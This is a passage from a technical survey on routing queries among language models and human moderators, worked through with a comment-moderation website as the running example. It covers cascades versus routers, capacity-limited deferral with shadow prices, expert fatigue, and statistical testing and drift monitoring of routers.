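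Feng and colleagues compared routers on 18 open models and varied the weight on cost. RouterDC ranked first on general questions when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost counted most. On questions about images and video, MLPRouter ranked near the bottom when quality mattered most, but first once the weights on quality and cost were 0.6 and 0.4. A team therefore has to compare routers using its own weights on quality and cost.

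They also report that learned routing beat the strongest fixed model by 14.6%, which matches the scores on general questions of 80.56 for RouterDC and 70.29 for always using the largest model. Their only fixed baselines were the largest and smallest of the 18 models, so one of the other 16 may have been better than both.

Huang and colleagues' system uses cascade routing, with up to three calls per question, and learns from the quality and total cost of the result. On ten benchmarks from LLMRouterBench, it scored 59.11% at a total cost of 10.64. Avengers-Pro, which picks models by cluster much as UniRoute does, scored 59.10% at a cost of 16.12, so Huang and colleagues' system cost 34% less for nearly the same score.

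For comparison, always using Qwen3-235B scored 54.70% at a cost of 6.98, and always using GPT-5 scored 65.12% at a cost of 124.81. Huang and colleagues trained 21 versions of their system with different weights on cost and plotted the ones with the best test results. Choosing versions by test results makes a system look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

Tariq and Guinan avoided this problem by fixing their routers before they collected any answers to their 144 test questions from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. In a pilot, two routers had collapsed and sent all 120 questions to Haiku. In the main study, one router used only the question, and a second system used Haiku's answer to decide whether to call another model. Both had a budget of $0.678 per 1,000 questions. The baseline was a random mixture that sent 95% of the questions to Haiku and 5% to GPT-5.6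 Luna.

The router got 86 questions right and the system that read Haiku's answer got 87, while the mixture would get about 85 on average. Their gains over the mixture were 0.66 percentage points (95% interval −0.28 to 2.25) and 1.35 points (−0.14 to 3.47), so both could be due to chance. A simple rule that called Luna whenever Haiku failed to give an answer got 92 right but cost $0.710 per 1,000 questions, slightly over the budget.

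The budget in this study was very tight. Sonnet 5.5 got 99 questions right at $7.86 per 1,000. It gave about 49 more correct answers per 1,000 questions than the simple rule and cost $7.15 more, or about 15 cents per extra correct answer. If an error costs more than 15 cents, always using Sonnet is better than the simple rule and both learned systems.

Tariq and Guinan then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 40 questions. Each model got 30 right, and at least one was right on 33, so even a perfect router would have gotten only three more right than either model alone. None of their routers got more than 30 right. Always using Astra cost about six times as much as always using Gemini, so Gemini alone was the better choice.

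### Routing or cascading

As the first section showed, a cascade costs more than a router by the amount spent running the cheap model on questions it passes on. Elbakoury and colleagues compare monthly costs for 2 million questions and three models that cost $0.0006, $0.006 and $0.015 per question. In both designs, the models give 90%, 8% and 2% of the final answers, respectively. Always using the most expensive model costs $30,000 a month.

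The router costs $2,772, including $132 for the routing itself. The cascade costs $3,066, because it runs two or three models on the harder questions and adds $66 of automatic checks. If a mid-priced language model judged each answer instead, the checks would cost $13,200 and the cascade's total would be $16,200, almost six times the router's.

With two models, a cascade is cheaper than always calling the expensive one if the share of the cheap model's answers it accepts is greater than the cheap model's cost divided by the expensive model's. For the cheapest and most expensive models here, that ratio is 4%. If the cheap model costs half as much, the cascade has to accept more than half of its answers.

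A cascade can give better answers than a router, although the comparison so far assumes they are equally good. Suppose two models are each right half the time and their mistakes are independent. A router that can't tell which questions suit which model is right half the time. A cascade with a perfect check keeps the first model's right answers and sends the other questions to the second model, so it is right 75% of the time.

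Real checks make mistakes, but a cascade can still beat the best router. On the website, the best router sends every technical comment to the large model, at an expected cost of 0.07 each, or 7 per 100 comments. A cascade would have the small model label them first, at no charge. Of 100 technical comments, the small model labels 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. Suppose the check sends the large model 7 of the correctly labeled comments and 27 of the mislabeled ones. The site then accepts 3 wrong labels, at a cost of 3, and sends 34 comments to the large model, at a cost of 34 × 0.07 = 2.38. The total is 5.38, compared with 7 for the router.

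If the check catches only 21 of the 30 wrong labels, the total is 9 + 28 × 0.07 = 10.96, and the router is better. The two designs have the same total when the check catches about 84% of the wrong labels.

This calculation assumes that the large model is as accurate on the comments it receives as on technical comments in general. If all five of its mistakes per 100 comments are on comments that the small model also gets wrong, the check has to catch about 95% of the wrong labels.

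Elbakoury and colleagues measured this effect on 1,319 school mathematics problems. GPT-6 Luna answered first, a second call to Luna rated its confidence in the answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when confidence was low. Sol answered 97.9% of all the problems correctly but only 94.1% of those passed to it. The cascade still matched Sol's overall accuracy and cost 2.19 times less, or 2.70 times less if the confidence ratings are not counted. On 2,500 other problems, a router that read only the question did no better than a random mixture of the two models at the same cost.

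A cascade is better when the cheap model is much cheaper, a reliable check exists, and it is hard to tell from the question alone which model will be right. Code that has to pass a set of tests is a good example. A router is better when the fees are close, users can't wait for two answers, or checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it. Elbakoury and colleagues tested one confidence check on small Qwen models and found that about 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

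*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a small predictor on a cheap model's internal activity after the model has read the question but before it writes an answer. If the predictor predicts that the cheap model will fail, the system sends the question to a stronger one. On mathematics problems, this matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. The website could do this with its own small model but not with a rented one, since vendors usually don't expose that activity.

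Neither design helps when every model lacks the knowledge to answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) dropped its comparison of checks on PopQA, a set of factual questions, because the stronger model also lacked the necessary facts. Passing questions to it added cost without improving the answers.

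## Deferring to people with limited time

A fee per question describes a rented language model well because the vendor will answer as many questions as the site pays for, but a moderator's hours are limited. The website's best router sends the moderator every ambiguous comment, or 1,000 of the 10,000 that arrive each day. At a minute each, these take 16 hours and 40 minutes, which is too long for one person's workday even though the $0.40 fee covers the wages. People also get tired, differ in skill, and let work pile up.

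### The price of a scarce person

Suppose the site has one moderator, who can handle 500 comments a day, or 5% of the total. The Bayes-optimal rule no longer works, because each comment sent to the moderator takes a slot that another comment could have used.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, derive the best rule under such limits. They call the experts agents and write μ_a(x) for agent a's expected reward on input x, usually its chance of being right. Each agent has to handle a fixed share α_a of the inputs, and the shares add up to 1. The best policy is

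φ*(x) = the a with the largest μ_a(x) − λ_a

where λ_a is a constant for each agent, called its *shadow price*.

To see why, suppose a policy gives each agent a its share α_a of the inputs and incurs a penalty λ_a whenever it uses agent a. The average penalty is Σ_a λ_a α_a, regardless of which inputs go to which agent. The policy's average reward is therefore this constant plus its average of μ_a(x) − λ_a. Choosing the agent with the largest μ_a(x) − λ_a for every input maximizes that average. So if some set of penalties makes this rule give every agent exactly its share, the rule is optimal. When agents tie, the router splits the tied inputs at random in proportions that give each agent its share.

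A cost is a negative reward, so in the terms used for the website the rule becomes

r(x) = the j with the smallest C_j(x) + λ_j

Only the moderator has a limit, so both models have a price of zero. The moderator's price is also zero if the router would send the moderator 5% of comments or fewer without a price.

On ambiguous comments, the expected cost is 0.25 for the moderator and 0.42 for the large model. If the moderator's price is below 0.17, all the ambiguous comments go to the moderator, which is twice the limit. If it is above 0.17, none do. The price is therefore exactly 0.17, where the two experts tie, and half of the ambiguous comments go to the large model. The expected deferral loss is

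0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.42 = 0.0665

compared with 0.058 without the limit. The difference costs the site $170 a day.

The price is also the value of one more slot, which is 0.17 × $2 = $0.34 after subtracting the $0.40 cost of the moderator's minute. If overtime raises that cost to $0.60, each extra comment the moderator reviews still saves $0.14, so the site should pay for overtime.

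Splitting the ambiguous comments at random is best only if the router can't tell them apart. Suppose the large model is right 50% of the time on one half and 70% on the other, the moderator is right 95% of the time on both, and the router can tell which half a comment belongs to. The moderator's advantage is then 0.27 on the first half and 0.07 on the second. Sending only the first half to the moderator lowers the expected loss from 0.0665 to 0.0615, or $100 a day. A scarce expert should get the inputs on which it has the largest advantage, which aren't always those it handles best. The moderator is most accurate on easy comments, but there the small model is nearly as accurate and costs nothing.

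When moderators differ in skill, each moderator's slots have a separate price. Suppose the site hires a second moderator who is right on 85% of ambiguous comments and also has 500 slots. All the ambiguous comments now go to people, and the loss is 0.063. Another slot for the better moderator is worth only 0.10, or $0.20, because it would be filled with a comment from the other moderator instead of one from the large model.

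### Estimating the price while the router runs

A real site doesn't know the right price in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate it with a running count for each agent, called a virtual queue, although no task actually waits in it. After each task, the count changes to

Q_a ← max(0, Q_a + 1[agent a got the task] − α_a)

and the router uses η·Q_a as the agent's price, where η is a constant that the site chooses. For the moderator, the count rises by 0.95 with each comment received and falls by 0.05 with each comment that goes elsewhere.

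With η = 0.01, the price starts at zero and all the ambiguous comments go to the moderator. After about 340 comments, the moderator has received about 17 more than the limit allows, the price is near 0.17, and the router starts sending ambiguous comments to the large model. An excess of 17 hardly matters in a day of 10,000 comments.

A large η enforces the limit faster but makes the price jump. With η = 0.5, a single comment raises the moderator's price by 0.475, so the next 13 comments go elsewhere regardless of their content. The moderator gets about 4% of the comments instead of 5%. Wu and colleagues' bound on the lost reward also grows in proportion to η.

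They checked the method on a simulated problem with two agents whose exact prices they could calculate. The agents' shares were 30% and 70%, and the correct difference between their prices was 0.481. With η = 0.5, the counts gave an average difference of 0.471 over the last 500 of 5,000 tasks, and the agents received 30.0% and 70.0% of the tasks.

### Tests with people and models

The method also learns each agent's accuracy during service from the results of that agent's tasks. The limits help because every agent with a positive share keeps getting tasks, so the router can't stop using one after a few bad results. In the experiments, always using the current best estimates worked about as well as Thompson sampling, which adds some randomness to keep learning.

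Wu and colleagues compared the method with a random assignment that gave each agent the same share of tasks. In the test with a person, one human annotator and an image network classified noisy photographs into 16 categories. One was right on 77% of the images and the other on 86%. The router's only input was the amount of noise in each image. Depending on the shares and the learning method, the router's error rate was 1.26 to 4.21 percentage points below that of random assignment.

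That test had only one annotator and 200 images, each repeated ten times to make 2,000 tasks. The reported standard errors, at most 0.09 points, reflect variation from the order of the tasks, but not from using other people or images.

The gains were often larger when the experts were models instead of people. On a medical image task, two classifiers trained at different hospitals were each right 69% of the time. When each classifier took half the tasks, the error rate was 31% with random assignment and about 23% with the learned router. When two language models, Cohere Small and LLaMA-13B, answered 217 questions on college chemistry and US foreign policy, the error rate was 2.5 to 6.2 percentage points lower with the router than with random assignment.

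The set-up closest to the website has two agents with limits and a third that is free and unlimited. On data about bank customers, the router did better than the free agent alone and better than a random mixture of the other two. In all these tests, the router learned the right answer immediately after each task, which a website usually doesn't.

### When deferred comments have to wait

A limit on the daily total doesn't prevent a queue. If 60 ambiguous comments arrive within ten minutes, most of them wait even when the day's total is well under 500. Suppose each minute of delay costs the site $0.01, which is 0.005 in units of one error. A 34-minute wait then cancels the moderator's advantage of 0.17, so if 34 comments are already waiting, the next one should go to the large model. The true cut-off is lower, because each new comment also delays the ones behind it.

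*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for this problem when a language model answers first and the system then accepts the answer or sends the question to people. A wrong answer costs c_e, a deferral costs c_exp, and each waiting question costs c_hold per time step. The system defers when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the deferral cost plus the future cost of a longer queue.

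In their main experiments, c_e is 1, c_exp is 0.25 and c_hold is 0.03, and the reviewers finish a question in 35% of time steps. If waiting added no cost, the system would defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With an empty queue, a deferred question waits almost two steps on average, so the threshold is at most 69%. With five questions already in the queue, a deferred question waits about 16 steps, which adds a cost of 0.48 and lowers the threshold to at most 27%.

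The system also has to learn how often the model is right, and it can learn this only from the reviewers' finished answers. If it accepts the model's answer without review, it never finds out whether that answer was correct. If the model is right by luck in the first few reviews at some confidence level, a system that trusts the average so far would accept every later answer at that level, and no new review would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues instead use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the finished reviews. This makes the system defer more often at first, while allowing for the length of the queue.

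They tested two small Qwen models on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions. Each model answered a question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. They measured each method's extra cost compared with the best policy for someone who already knows the model's accuracy at each confidence level. Over 100,000 questions, a slightly less cautious version of their method had the lowest extra cost in all six combinations of model and question set.

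Treating the confidence score as the probability of being right worked fairly well in mathematics, but on the medical questions its extra cost was 20 to 65 times that of the best method. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. The experiments used simulated reviewers that were always right, which would be a generous assumption for a human moderator.

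### Experts who get tired

If a person's accuracy falls with each case, deferring a comment now makes later deferrals less valuable. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models accuracy as a function of the number of cases the person has already handled. Accuracy rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. In the paper's CIFAR-100 experiments, the simulated person starts at 70–90% accuracy, peaks at 80–100% after 5 to 20 images, and eventually drops towards 40–50%. The classifier's accuracy stays at 65%, so the person is more accurate than the classifier until fatigue sets in.

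The FALCON system uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on the total reward over a whole session. The policy's decision on each image depends on the image and the person's workload so far. The person's share of the images has an upper and a lower limit, each with its own penalty, which increases during training when the system breaks that limit.

The measure was accuracy averaged over all the ways of dividing the work, from everything to the person to everything to the classifier. When the researchers trained each system on the fatigue pattern it would face, the results on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were:

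| Simulated fatigue | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Normal | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Rapid | 67.4 | 72.4 |

The advantage is small when the person barely tires. Zhang and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from a study of mammogram reading, in which radiologists' recall (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still performed better, but they applied the curve to a simulated person looking at colon tissue.

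*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues also searched the human labels in CIFAR-10H for declines in accuracy and found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. This shows that such declines happen, but not how common they are.

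Their router considers how far into the session the person is and, where known, whether the person was right on recent deferred images. They trained it on the accuracy curves of three annotators and then replayed the annotators' real answers in their original order. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a router that ignored time. Each annotator had only 200 answers, and the third gain could be due to chance. In simulations, withholding feedback on past answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing how accuracy usually changes during a session.

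The two papers differ on what causes the decline. In Zhang and colleagues' model, only deferred cases tire the person, so deferring fewer cases early helps keep the person accurate later. In Mou and colleagues' model, accuracy depends on the time, regardless of how many cases the person gets, so holding cases back doesn't help. The morning decline among radiologists fits both explanations because they were reading throughout.

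For the website, only severe fatigue would change the best choice. On ambiguous comments, the moderator costs less than the large model as long as the moderator is right more than 78% of the time. A 12-point fall in accuracy, like the one in the mammogram study, would take the moderator from 95% to 83%. The moderator would still be the better choice, but each slot would be worth $0.10 instead of $0.34.

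### Labelling data with a limited number of reviewers

Companies that label large amounts of data face the same problem. Wayfair's router, which checks whether a photo can be a product's main image, has one budget for reasoning tokens and another for human reviews. Training sets a penalty on reasoning tokens, much like a shadow price. For human review, Lyu and colleagues use fixed thresholds instead. The router sends an image to a reviewer if it predicts that the model will probably fail both with and without reasoning, or if neither setting has a high enough chance of being right.

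They chose the thresholds so that people would review under 20% of the held-out images, but the router sent 21.7% of the test images to people. An overshoot like this would give the website's moderator about 40 extra comments a day. A running count would correct it automatically.

The router sent the more difficult images to reviewers. Without reasoning, the model was right on 40% of these images, compared with 68% overall. A simpler rule, which sent an image to a reviewer when the model reported low confidence, reached 82.0% accuracy with 20.0% of images reviewed. The full router reached 82.8% with 21.7% reviewed. The extra reviews can account for this difference. The model would have been wrong on about 60% of the additional images, so reviewing them adds about one percentage point when every review counts as correct. The full router had a clearer advantage in reasoning tokens, saving 66%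 compared with 55% for the simpler rule.

The images on which both settings failed also tended to be ones people disagree about. For example, both settings failed on 17.4% of images when judging whether the product is the main focus, but they never failed together on the objective rules. Reviewers are therefore probably less accurate on the images they receive than on images in general. They would still be worth using, because they need to be right on only about 40% of these images to match the model.

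### Checking a label more than once

A second opinion may not be worth a reviewer's time if the second reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study this problem for labels from people and language models. They give the example of choosing the better of two written answers. If the judges all favour longer answers, two of them may approve the wrong one only because it is longer.

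Suppose a label has a 70% chance of being right, and each check approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks are independent, the chance that the label is right rises to 87.5% after one approval, 95.5% after two and 98.4% after three. Now suppose all the judges share a bias that makes them approve the same third of wrong labels 90% of the time, and they always reject the other two-thirds. Each check still approves 30% of wrong labels overall, so one approval again raises the chance to 87.5%. Further approvals leave it there, because the only wrong labels that pass the first check are those the bias favors, and the judges approve those as often as right ones.

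This affects when to stop checking. If an error costs 1 and a decisive check costs 0.10, a 12.5% chance of error justifies the check. A team that assumed independence would estimate that chance at 4.5% after two approvals and accept the label.

JABER keeps a probability for each combination of whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is present. It plans several steps ahead when choosing whether to accept the label, ask for another check, ask for a new label, refer the item to a final arbiter or leave it unresolved. A new label can help where another check can't, because the judge has to choose an answer instead of approving the existing one. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable in simulations, tracking the combinations reduced expected loss by 4.65% on average compared with tracking the two probabilities separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced it by 10.05%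 on average compared with looking one step ahead. In a test with real language models on the factual claims in FEVER, JABER made no labelling errors and cut costs by 2.67% compared with separate tracking and by 16.99% compared with looking one step ahead.

### When people get only the hard cases

Teams usually measure a person's accuracy on an ordinary mix of inputs, then deploy a router that sends that person only the hard ones. In the website's test of the moderator, only about 30 of the 300 comments were ambiguous, but after deployment the moderator would read 500 ambiguous comments in a row. Accuracy could fall because hard comments are more tiring, or because the moderator no longer sees ordinary comments to compare them with. It could also rise if practice on one kind of comment helps.

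The human data described above can't settle this, because Wu et al. and Mou et al. replayed answers from annotators who had not been working under a router that sent them only hard images. Zhang et al. assume that every case is equally tiring, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, and Mou et al. note that fatigue may depend on a case's difficulty. Saketos et al. add that questions on which the model has low confidence may take longer to review, which would also lengthen the queue.

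In the running example, if the moderator still takes one minute per comment, the moderator's accuracy on ambiguous comments would have to fall from 95% to 78% before the large model became the better choice. That is a larger fall than in either study of radiologists. A smaller fall is enough if the comments also take longer. At 85% accuracy, the large model becomes the better choice once the moderator takes more than 1 minute and 21 seconds per comment.

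One remedy is to mix some easy comments into the moderator's work, but this is expensive when slots are scarce. Each easy comment costs 0.19 more with the moderator than with the small model, and it pushes an ambiguous comment to the large model, which costs another 0.17, for a total of $0.72. Using 50 of the 500 slots this way costs $36 a day, which pays off only if it raises the moderator's accuracy on the other 450 comments by more than 4 percentage points. To test this, the site could have a panel label some ambiguous comments, then give them to the moderator on days with mixed work and on days with only ambiguous comments.

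## Testing a router and noticing when it stops working

Before relying on its router, the website should check that the router costs less than sending every comment to the large model. It also has to keep checking, because comments, models and people change. The figures below ignore the limit on the moderator's time.

### The test

1. Hold out labelled comments that played no part in training the small model or the router, or in choosing the router's settings. Record every expert's answer to each one.
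2. Run the finished router on these comments, look up the cost of the expert it picks for each, and take the average.
3. Add the cost of running the router itself.
4. Calculate the same average, on the same comments, for the best single expert, for a random mix of experts that spends as much as the router, and for the hindsight oracle.

With a full cost matrix, the site can score any number of policies without asking the experts again. At the prices in the running example, the matrix costs $880 for 2,000 comments, plus $2,400 if a panel of three labels them.

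Step 3 matters most when the router is a language model. If the site paid the large model $0.04 to read each comment and choose an expert, routing would cost 0.020 per comment and cancel most of the 0.023 gain. When a system makes several calls, Feng and colleagues count the cost of all of them, including calls that split up a question or combine the answers.

With enough comments, the website's test would give these results:

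| Policy | Average fee | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best router | 0.026 | 3.2% | 0.058 |
| Large model for every comment | 0.020 | 6.1% | 0.081 |
| Random mix, 97% large model and 3% moderator | 0.026 | 6.0% | 0.086 |
| Random mix with the router's own shares | 0.026 | 11.4% | 0.140 |
| Hindsight oracle | 0.007 | 0.1% | 0.009 |

Both random mixes cost as much as the router but don't use the content of the comments, so comparing the router with them shows how much it gains from that content. The 97/3 mix is the fairer comparison because no other random mix makes fewer errors at the same cost. The random baseline in *LLMRouterBench* is easier to beat because it picks every model equally often. On the website, that baseline would cost 0.158.

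The site should choose its best single expert using data other than the test comments, such as the comments it used to tune the router. If it uses the test comments, the winner's score includes some luck, and Shihab and colleagues show that the usual confidence interval is not valid. On 200 school mathematics problems, the usual 95% interval for the gap between the oracle and the best of eight models ran from 14.7 to 26.2 percentage points. An interval that accounted for the choice of model ran from 4.1 to 35.6.

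They also calculated an interval for how much the best of eleven policies gained over the best single model. The interval's lower end was zero on all four benchmarks, although the best router's measured gains were 1.4 to 2.6 points. These intervals are deliberately cautious, but 200 or 300 questions are probably too few to establish such a small gain anyway.

Another useful baseline is a lookup table that sends each type of input to the expert with the best record on it. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the oracle answered 31 more questions correctly than the best single model, and choosing one model per task type recovered 19 of them. That result overstates how well the table works, because the paper used the same answers to choose the models and to score them. But LLMRouterBench also found that the leading routers did about as well as giving each data set its best model.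 A router that can't beat such a table has therefore probably learned little beyond recognising the type of question.

### How many comments the test needs

Most comments cost the website almost nothing and a few cost about 1, so the cost per comment under the best router has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The standard error of the average cost is about 0.013 with 200 comments and 0.004 with 2,000. The best router's average cost is 0.023 lower than the large model's, which is less than two standard errors with 200 comments, and the large model's average is uncertain too.

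The site can reduce the noise by subtracting the router's cost from the large model's on each comment and averaging the differences. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this *paired* comparison in general. For two policies A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

If comments that are costly under one policy tend to be costly under the other, the covariance is positive and cancels part of the noise. On the website, both policies send technical comments to the large model, so the cost difference on those comments is always zero.

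If the experts make independent mistakes, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.30 when the two averages come from separate samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the site needs about 725 comments with pairing and 1,375 per policy without it. If the experts' mistakes overlap as much as possible, the paired test needs only about 460. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many comments.

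Shihab and colleagues also use McNemar's test, which compares error rates by counting the inputs on which exactly one policy is right. In a test of 2,000 comments, only the router would be right on about 88, and only the large model on about 30. The other 1,882 comments don't affect the comparison, because the two policies are either both right or both wrong on them.

Comments from the same thread resemble each other, so ten from one thread give less information than ten from different threads. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the paired standard error for related questions. If every thread in the test has ten comments, and the cost differences within a thread have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be for independent comments. The site then needs nearly 1,400 comments instead of 725.

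*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the sample size needed to detect a given gap. Its documentation cites earlier work showing that standard-sized language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report as significant.

### Varying the fees

A test at one set of fees shows how the router does if the site has priced errors correctly. To see what happens otherwise, the site can multiply every fee by a number λ, let the router choose again, and record the error rate and the real spending. For the website's best router, this gives:

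| λ | Easy / technical / ambiguous | Fees per comment | Error rate | Best random mix at the same spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Large / large / moderator | $0.076 | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 to 1.9 | Small / large / moderator | $0.052 | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| 1.9 to 5 | Small / large / large | $0.016 | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| 5 to 12.5 | Small / large / small | $0.012 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| Above 12.5 | Small / small / small | $0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |

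In a plot of error rate against spending, the router's advantage is the gap between its curve and the random mix's. The slope of the router's curve shows how much it costs to avoid one more error. Moving from the third row to the second costs $0.036 per comment and avoids 0.035 errors, or about $1.03 per error avoided. Moving from the second to the first costs $4 per error avoided. The site values avoiding an error at $2, so it should choose the second row.

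LLMRouterBench also reports the most a router can cut costs without being less accurate than the best single model. The website's router could match the large model's 6.1% error rate by sending about 17% of the ambiguous comments to the moderator and the rest to the large model. This would lower the cost per comment by about 45%, from $0.04 to $0.022.

A router trained with a surrogate loss must be retrained for each value of λ. A comparison between methods is fair only if each method gets the same tuning effort at every λ. Montreuil and colleagues ensured this in their work on correcting answers.

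### The cheapest router that passes

Many teams set a quality target and then choose the cheapest router that meets it. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, tested how often the chosen router actually meets the target. Their routers can decline to answer some requests. The team promises a maximum error rate on answered requests and a minimum share of requests answered. The team then measures every candidate on an audit sample and drops those that miss either target. The cheapest one left is the *cheapest feasible* router.

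The study used 19 task families from RouterBench and split each one 20 times, with 20% of the data for building the candidates, 20% for the audit and 60% for the final test. Across six sets of targets, at least one candidate passed the audit in 91.82% of trials. In 32.22% of those cases, the chosen router missed a target on the test data. Half of the misses were smaller than two percentage points, and the average was 3.15 points. The misses more often involved answering too few requests than making too many errors.

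The routers were audited on data that weren't used to build them, so reuse of the building data can't explain the failures. The measured error rate is noisy, and choosing the cheapest candidate that passes favours routers that were lucky in the audit. Suppose the limit is 30% and a cheap router's true error rate is 31%. It has about a 40% chance of passing an audit of 200 requests. With five such routers and independent luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 92%, and the team will choose it over a better router that costs more. Real candidates are audited on the same requests, so their luck is partly shared and that chance is lower.

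Choosing the router on one sample and checking it on a second helped only partly. The routers that passed the second check still missed a target 21.08% of the time.

Hu and colleagues propose a stricter check called MARC. Its practical version, MARC-P, works as follows:

1. Resample the audit records 1,000 times to see how much each candidate's results could vary by chance.
2. Take a pessimistic value from that range and require it to beat both targets by five percentage points.
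3. Among the candidates that pass and cost at most 25% more than the cheapest of them, pick the one with the most room to spare.
4. If no candidate passes, deploy nothing.

MARC-S uses a correction that covers all the candidates at once. The study also tried simple fixed margins and Learn-then-Test, an established method with formal guarantees:

| Rule | Trials with a router deployed | Deployed routers that missed a target |
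|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Passes by 5 points | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Passes by 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| Passes by 15 points | 82.74% | 0.38% |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% |
| MARC-S, 2-point margin | 71.93% | 0.21% |
| Learn-then-Test | 78.38% | 0.12% |

MARC-P mostly replaced the cheapest router with a more expensive one instead of deploying nothing. When the aim was the lowest average cost, the routers it deployed cost more than twice as much per request as the cheapest feasible ones. In a separate experiment with an audit of 40% of the data, using a flat 10-point margin led to deploying a failing router in 0.44% of trials, compared with 0.42% for MARC-P. A team with a large audit sample can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple margin.

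The problem also occurred with routers that read the question. In a second set of tests, the cheapest feasible router missed a target in 334 of 983 deployments, while the router MARC-P chose missed one in 31 of 828.

Suppose the website promises an error rate below 4%. Its best router has a true error rate of 3.2%, but if it also has a 3.2% error rate on 200 audited comments, the one-sided 90% upper confidence bound is about 4.8%. The site needs about 800 audited comments to bring that bound down to 4%.

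All these failures happened on random splits of the same data, without any change in the questions or the models.

### Input shift and expert drift

In an *input shift*, different comments arrive, but each expert is as accurate as before on each kind of comment. In *expert drift*, an expert's accuracy changes on the same kind of comment. Either can raise the average cost, so you can't tell them apart from the average cost alone. The controversy described earlier raised it from 0.058 to 0.209 even though the router was still making the best choices.

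The site can tell a shift in its inputs from a drifting expert by keeping two records. One is the share of comments that goes to each expert. These shares can move when the inputs shift, but they stay the same when an expert gets worse, because the router's only input is the comment. The other is each expert's error rate on each kind of comment, which is measured on a small labelled sample and changes when an expert drifts.

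Routers have the most trouble with kinds of input that were absent from training. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a router that finds the 100 training questions most similar in meaning to a new one and picks the model with the best results on those. On familiar tasks, it did as well as or better than many more complex routers. The paper then tested the router on a whole task family left out of training, scoring quality minus weighted cost. The router averaged 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT, another routing benchmark, slightly worse than always using the best single model, which scored 0.6618 and 0.7575.

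Normally, over 95% of the 100 neighbours come from the new question's own family. Without that family, a single other family supplied 78% of them on RouterBench and 84% on SPROUT. It resembled the new questions in topic or format, but it was rarely the family that best predicted which model would do well. Torti and colleagues then measured similarity using the internal activity of a small language model as it read the question. The scores rose to 0.7007 and 0.7731, above the best single model on both benchmarks.

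The loss is smaller when the new questions have the same format. *LLM Router* (2026) trained routers on 4,722 science and mathematics questions and tested them on 3,503 humanities and social science questions from the same benchmark. These routers scored 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than the same routers trained on the full mix. GraphRouter was the most accurate after full training but lost the most, so someone choosing a router by its accuracy on familiar questions would not have chosen the best one for the new subjects.

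A collapsed router can also look accurate until the questions change, because it is right only as often as its one choice suits them. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), one small model was the right choice for 79.3% of the questions, and the routers sent nearly everything to it. One router mistakenly sent it 621 harder questions and made the opposite mistake only once. That router's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 39.2% on medical questions.

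The website can prepare for this by testing on the latest month of comments, or on a forum section that it left out of training, as well as on a random sample.

### When the large model gets worse

Suppose the vendor updates the large model, and its accuracy on technical comments falls from 0.95 to 0.65. Its expected cost on those comments rises from 0.07 to 0.37. The small model and the moderator both have an expected cost of 0.30, but the small model should take over because it uses none of the moderator's time.

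An unchanged router would keep sending technical comments to the large model, and the average cost would rise from 0.058 to 0.148, an extra $1,800 a day on 10,000 comments. Sending those comments to the small model instead would save only $420 of that. The other $1,380 comes from losing a good expert, so the site would gain more by getting the old version back or finding another model.

The site could catch this with a small daily check. Each day, its panel would label 20 of the technical comments that the large model handled, for $24, and the site would raise an alarm if four or more of the model's answers were wrong. This would give a false alarm about once in nine weeks if the model's accuracy stayed at 95%, and would have a 96% chance of raising the alarm on the first day if accuracy fell to 65%. The check would often miss a smaller fall, but the large model remains the best choice for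 technical comments until its accuracy drops below 72%.

The site can also send the large model the same 300 labelled technical comments every night, for $12. The comments never change, so if accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the model.

People change more gradually, often in a pattern a router can learn. Mou and colleagues, whose results with tired annotators appear in the previous section, give the deferral part of their system a memory of the session so far. They train it on ordered sequences of inputs, with a time-dependent version of the cross-entropy surrogate.

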